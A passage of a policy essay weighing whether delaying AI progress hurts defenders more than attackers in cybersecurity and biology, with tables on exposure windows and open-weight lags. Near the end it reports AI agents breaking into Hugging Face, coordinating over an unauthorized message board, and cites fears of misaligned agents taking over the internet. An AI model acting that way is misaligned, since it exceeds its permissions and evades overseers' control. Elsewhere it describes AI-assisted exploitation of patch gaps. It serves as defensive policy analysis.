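A single wait of 60 to 90 days is shorter than the time any of these limits took to move. Even the estimated total delay of two to five months is slightly less than the six months that bpf's maintainers may have needed to get ahead. In five months, the engineers in the example would work through only about 640 of their 5,000 flaws. If a downstream stage is clearly the limit when a delay starts, it will probably still be the limit when the delay ends. The main exceptions are organizations like Mozilla, which would lose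 protection from the first day, though only for a few months.

Whether delaying AI capability slows defense can change during a delay of one or two years. If engineers received no new findings, a one-year delay would not slow defense unless their capacity doubled every three months or so. A two-year delay would slow it unless doubling took a year or more. Existing models would still be finding flaws, which could lengthen the time before either delay slowed defense. A government that fixed the length in advance would be guessing which of these conditions applied. An adjustable delay would need frequent reviews, since in January 2021 even a review every three months would barely have caught the change in what limited vaccination.

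Today's backlogs are almost no guide to the effects of a ten-year delay. Even with no growth in fixing capacity, 5,000 flaws would be fixed in 50 months if nobody found more. After ten years, half of the industrial equipment in the example would be new. In medicine, a sponsor could run five 24-month trials in a row, so the slow stages would also leave room for better designs. The AI Futures Project's Plan A would spread progress over the decade instead of stopping it, so most designs would arrive much less than ten years late. But a vaccine that only the most advanced AI could design might arrive too late for all five trials.

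## Whether a delay holds back attackers as much as defenders

A vaccine that arrives a year late does no harm if the virus it protects against also arrives a year late. The calculations so far have mostly counted what defenders lose from a delay. But the same delay can keep a new capability from attackers, so the loss to defense is a net figure:

net loss = harm that the delayed defenses would have prevented − harm from attacks that the delay prevents.

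Suppose a one-year delay leaves businesses with $50 million of extra damage from flaws that a better model would have helped them fix. If it also prevents $80 million of damage by attackers using that model, businesses come out $30 million ahead. If attackers can do most of the same harm with models they already have, so that the delay prevents only $10 million, businesses lose $40 million. (All these figures are invented.)

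### Why attackers can use a new model sooner

Attackers skip most of the downstream stages that slow defenders. They don't need anyone's approval, and they don't care if a hospital's equipment breaks. An attack may still be worthwhile if it fails against 99 targets out of 100, but a patch that breaks one computer in 100 is a serious failure.

An attacker can even use a defense before it reaches users. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, gave GLM 5.3, an AI model from the Chinese company Z.ai, fixes that were public in Firefox's code but had not yet reached users. The model turned them into working attacks on six versions of the browser, at roughly $1,000 each.

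This asymmetry is older than AI agents. In *The Exploit Was the Bottleneck*, an article from the venture capital firm a16z, Ezra and Zhang (2026) cite figures from the security company Mandiant on the average time between the announcement of a flaw and the first attack. It fell from 63 days in 2018–19 to five in 2023, and by 2025 the first attack came, on average, a week before the announcement. Ezra and Zhang think AI mainly lets more people attack as quickly as professionals already could, while patching has not sped up.

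Suppose attackers need one month to put a new model to use and defenders need nine. In the first year after its release, attackers can use it for eleven months and defenders for three. Delaying the release by a year therefore deprives attackers of eleven months of use in that period and defenders of only three.

However, the delay by itself doesn't shorten the time when attackers are ready and defenders are not. That period runs from month 1 to month 9 without the delay and from month 13 to month 21 with it, which is eight months in both cases. To shorten it, defenders have to do some of the work before the model arrives. If they can do six of their nine months' work in advance, for example by training staff and replacing old equipment, they are ready in month 15 and exposed for only two months.

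### Adaptation buffers

The time available for such work, between the first demonstration of a dangerous AI capability and its wide availability, is called an adaptation buffer. Helen Toner argues in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* that governments should plan around these buffers because they can't keep a given capability from terrorists forever. The best model may need a huge computing cluster at first, but the cost of matching it falls quickly. To deny the capability permanently, governments would have to restrict what more and more people do on ever smaller computers.

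Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) report in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* that training a program to classify a standard set of images with 93 percent accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Cheaper training lets more people reach a given level of performance, but it also lets the biggest spenders achieve more with the same money, so they tend to discover dangerous capabilities before everyone else. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) add in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* that controlling what developers build and release becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows. They urge work on reducing the harm a capability does once it has spread.

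Toner sees two ways to lengthen a buffer. Developers can delay the release of openly available versions, or researchers can forecast a dangerous capability earlier, so that preparation starts before anyone demonstrates it. Pacing doesn't necessarily lengthen the buffer, because it can delay the first demonstration as much as the capability's spread.

Ee and Kraprayoon (2026) warn in *Beyond Glasswing* that a buffer protects nobody if it goes unused, and they give China's zero-COVID policy as an example. After the first lockdowns, China kept the virus largely out of the country for about two years. But its vaccines were weaker than the mRNA vaccines used in the West, and many vulnerable old people didn't get vaccinated. When the policy ended, a wave of deaths followed. The authorities had not made enough use of the delay to vaccinate the elderly.

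For software, Ee and Kraprayoon want governments to decide which defenders need help first, pay for tools that a water company or hospital can actually run, and send engineers to install them. One American program is already spending more than $40 million on tools to find and patch flaws in hospital systems. Ee and Kraprayoon acknowledge that buffers also delay useful products, prevent outsiders from checking what developers say about restricted models, and leave defenders without access behind those who have it.

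Project Glasswing gave defenders a buffer of this kind, and some used it better than others. About six months after it began, the best open-weight model scored 160 on an index of hacking ability, compared with 165 for Mythos Preview (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Mozilla had used the time well, but open-source maintainers still had to patch most of the flaws reported to them.

### How far behind open-weight models are

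How long a buffer lasts depends partly on how soon open-weight models match the best closed ones, which people can use only through the developer. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can remove its safeguards, and the developer can't take the model back.

Estimates of the lag vary with the abilities compared. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) and the research group Epoch AI use broad indexes of ability. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares the length of tasks the models can complete. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* and the UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* cover only hacking and related skills.

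| Estimate | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability, best Chinese open-weight model | 3 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability, best American open-weight model | 6 months |
| Epoch AI, average since January 2026 | General ability | 4 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of tasks | 4.4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber skills | 4 to 7 months |
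| Barry, October 2026 | Cyber skills | 6 to 7 months |

AISI had measured a cyber lag of 6 to 10 months for most of 2025, so the lag had shortened by July. Barry's slightly longer estimate in October doesn't show that it has since grown, because the tests and models are different. Raschka counts the lag from the day a closed model became public, but its developer may have had an equally good model for months by then, so the buffer can be longer than the lag.

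When models improve quickly, a few months can make a large difference in ability. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes a test by the British and American governments of the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3 on 41 flaws. Kimi K3 didn't achieve the most serious kind of break-in on any of them, while the best closed models did so on about twenty. In a simulated company network, Kimi K3 completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, compared with six or seven times for the strongest closed models. Delaying closed models of that strength would have denied attackers abilities that open-weight models could not yet supply.

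### An attack with a model anyone could download

Many attackers don't need that strength. On August 31, 2026, a probably Russian-speaking attacker used hundreds of AI agents to attack PaperCut, a print-management program. According to GreyNoise, a security company that monitors attacks through its own sensors, the agents broke into at least 440 servers at 395 identified organizations in 48 countries. Nearly half of the servers belonged to schools and other educational institutions. The agents first broke in less than four hours after the attacker started, and the next day they got into 11 organizations in 26 seconds.

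The agents ran on what Ezra and Zhang describe as a cheap, open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The attacker directed the agents through a coding tool made by OpenAI but didn't use OpenAI's models. PaperCut had announced the flaws four days earlier, so the attacker didn't need a better model to find them. Delaying the leading AI companies by a year would not have prevented this attack, but installing the fix within those four days would have.

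The count may overstate the damage. GreyNoise saw the attacker take control of the wider network at only 12 organizations, though the attacker had not followed up everywhere. Ordinary protections still worked in at least one case, where a Cloudflare firewall blocked the attack completely.

Running such a model costs very little. AISI estimates that one long simulated attack costs about $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro and roughly $85 with the Claude models it tested, although DeepSeek's model didn't get as far. Unit 42, the security firm Palo Alto Networks' research team, has found another campaign whose operator relied mainly on a DeepSeek model.

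Attackers also have a backlog of known flaws that many organizations have not patched. Ezra and Zhang report that attackers have been seen using only about 6 percent of published flaws, and cite lack of time as one explanation. Sanabria (2026), in *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index*, suspects that attackers have little reason to look for new flaws while old ones still work. If so, a delay that leaves new flaws undiscovered does little to hold attackers back, just as it does little harm to maintainers who already have more reports than they can handle. Existing models already cheaply provide the labor that attackers have lacked.

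Attackers who target well-maintained software like Firefox usually need a flaw that nobody has fixed, so a better model would help them more. But it would also help Mozilla's engineers, who can fix the flaws it finds within weeks. A delay therefore holds back both attackers and defenders more at well-defended companies than at organizations that install patches slowly.

### Whom each kind of delay holds back

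A halt to training would keep the next model from everyone but leave existing models in use. A limit on AI-driven AI research, such as Amodei's waiting period, would only delay later models somewhat, for attackers and defenders alike. Restricted release gives vetted defenders a model before the public gets it.

The table shows how these apply to the earlier example, in which attackers need one month with a new model and defenders need nine. It assumes that attackers can't get the same capability elsewhere and that defenders do no work in advance.

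| Measure | Attackers ready | Defenders ready | Time exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No delay | Month 1 | Month 9 | 8 months |
| Halt to training for 12 months | Month 13 | Month 21 | 8 months |
| Limit on AI research that delays the model by 3 months | Month 4 | Month 12 | 8 months |
| Restricted release for 6 months: vetted defenders | Month 7 | Month 9 | 2 months |
| Restricted release for 6 months: everyone else | Month 7 | Month 15 | 8 months |

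Only restricted release shortens the exposure, and only for the defenders given access. Ee and Kraprayoon note that Glasswing's first partners were mostly large American firms. Hospitals and water companies benefit indirectly when a vetted supplier fixes software they use, but they still have to install the fix.

A government can also exclude the wrong users. When the United States restricted foreigners' access to Anthropic's two most advanced models in June 2026, the company couldn't quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it withdrew the models worldwide. Businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning, as Woodward and Rogoyski point out, but attackers who ran open-weight models could keep using them.

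Restricted release stops working once an open-weight model catches up, which now takes about half a year for cyber skills. A halt that bound every developer, including those that release open weights, would prevent that. Vetted defenders could then keep their lead while the halt lasted.

### If only some countries slow down

A halt that binds only the leading companies can give other developers time to catch up. Suppose those developers are six months behind. If they make progress independently, the gap shrinks by a month for every month of delay. If they depend on copying the leaders, they slow down too, and the gap stays at six months.

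| Delay at the leading companies | Buffer if others slow down too | Buffer if others keep going |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 months | 6 months |
| 3 months | 6 months | 3 months |
| 5 months | 6 months | 1 month |
| 12 months | 6 months | None; others get there 6 months earlier |

Lifland estimated delays of two to five months for Amodei's waiting period. These would use up a third to five sixths of the buffer in the last column. By Raschka's measure of general ability, the best Chinese open-weight model is three months behind, so a delay confined to the United States could remove that lead.

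The last column is probably too pessimistic about long delays, because two conditions make it easier for trailing developers to catch up than to overtake. Some developers train their models on the output of better ones, a practice that Ee and Kraprayoon call profoundly difficult to stop, and they would have less to copy if the leaders slowed down. Chinese developers are also short of chips. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that 72 percent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China.

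If a Chinese company took the lead and released its model openly, defenders could download it too. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, an earlier Z.ai model, to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents attacked it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Defenders would still lose their head start, which matters because attackers adapt faster. Papadatos, a critic of open release, told The Next Web that a ransomware crew can change tactics in a week and a hospital can't. The outcome would be worse if a hostile government kept the better model for its own hackers.

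### Does AI raise biological risk before lowering it?

Michael Dickens argues in *AI will make biological extinction risks worse before it makes them better* (2026) that AI would increase the danger of engineered pandemics before it could protect humanity from them. Some people want to hurry toward superintelligence for that protection. Nobody today knows how to make a pathogen that would kill everyone, but AI speeds up biology in general, which brings that knowledge closer even if no model helps with weapons. If AI packed a century of research into ten years, people might face the danger by 2036, with much less time to prepare. Dickens thinks AI could remove the risk completely only by controlling what everyone does, which would itself be dangerous.

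If Dickens is right, a delay would postpone the danger, but whether it would also reduce it depends on what people do in the meantime. If each advance in biology carries the same risk however quickly it comes, slower progress only spreads that risk over more years. Any reduction in the total risk has to come from work that takes calendar time, such as stockpiling respirators or passing laws.

A commenter on the essay replied that even a short lead is enough for defenders, because companies with early access to Mythos Preview can patch every flaw it finds before attackers get a similar model. Glasswing's record shows that this is too optimistic even for software, at least where volunteers do the patching. Another comment expresses doubt that defenders have the advantage in biology. Pilz and colleagues also warn that biotechnology may favor attackers so heavily that better models can't make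 up for it. A six-month lead is also far too short for a vaccine that needs a 24-month trial.

But attackers in biology also have work left after the design stage. They must obtain materials, do difficult laboratory work and release the result before anyone is harmed. Governments can slow those steps. Toner's suggestions include screening orders for synthetic DNA, as well as stockpiling protective equipment and improving disease monitoring. None of these measures requires a better AI model, so defenders could use a delay to put them in place.

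Dickens sets aside the question of whether attack is easier than defense, because the ability to cause extinction would rise from zero either way. The question still matters for judging a delay, because a delay might also hold back vaccines against smaller pandemics, which are more likely than one that kills everyone. Another commenter objects to treating AI progress as one thing to speed up or slow down, because developers could gather data and train models specifically for monitoring and defense at any overall pace.

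### When the new model is the threat

A delay holds back the attacker itself when the danger comes from a misaligned new model. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that in the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's agents used an unauthorized message board to coordinate a break-in that lasted several days. Amodei worried in September that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable but equally misaligned group of agents could take over the entire internet. A delay would give researchers more time to study existing agents before more capable ones arrive. Amodei says a delay would have been pointless in 2023, when models were too weak to misbehave in instructive ways.

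A delay can be worthwhile here even if it makes the defense arrive later. Suppose researchers need 24 months to develop safeguards for a model that will arrive in month 12, and that the model would double their speed. They would finish in month 18, after six months in which the model was in use without adequate safeguards. If the model arrives in month 24 instead, they get no help from it and also finish in month 24. The safeguards are six months later, but nobody uses the model without them. (These numbers are illustrative, and they assume that researchers can do all the work with existing models.)

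Uptake should also be much quicker than in software or medicine. Only the few companies that build and run the most capable models have to adopt a new safeguard, rather than thousands of hospitals. Those companies also decide when to use a new model, so they can wait until the safeguard is ready, whereas a health ministry can't postpone an outbreak. Since adoption can be this fast, the limit is more likely to be research, and slow uptake gives little reason to think that little is lost by a delay. The better reason is that a delay also postpones the threat.

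Even a few companies can be slow to use precautions they already have. Woodward and Rogoyski blame the Hugging Face incident on human failures, since OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards and had not isolated the test properly. They argue that any organization can practice containment without owning a frontier model. OpenAI could have prevented that break-in with better isolation, without delaying AI capability.

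More people also have to adopt safeguards once a developer releases a comparable model's weights, because everyone who downloads the model can choose whether to use them. If open-weight developers kept developing models while the leading companies waited, they could release a dangerous one before anyone had safeguards for it. Toner excludes AI takeover from the argument for adaptation buffers, because people have long experience with the misuse of new tools but none with machines more capable than themselves.
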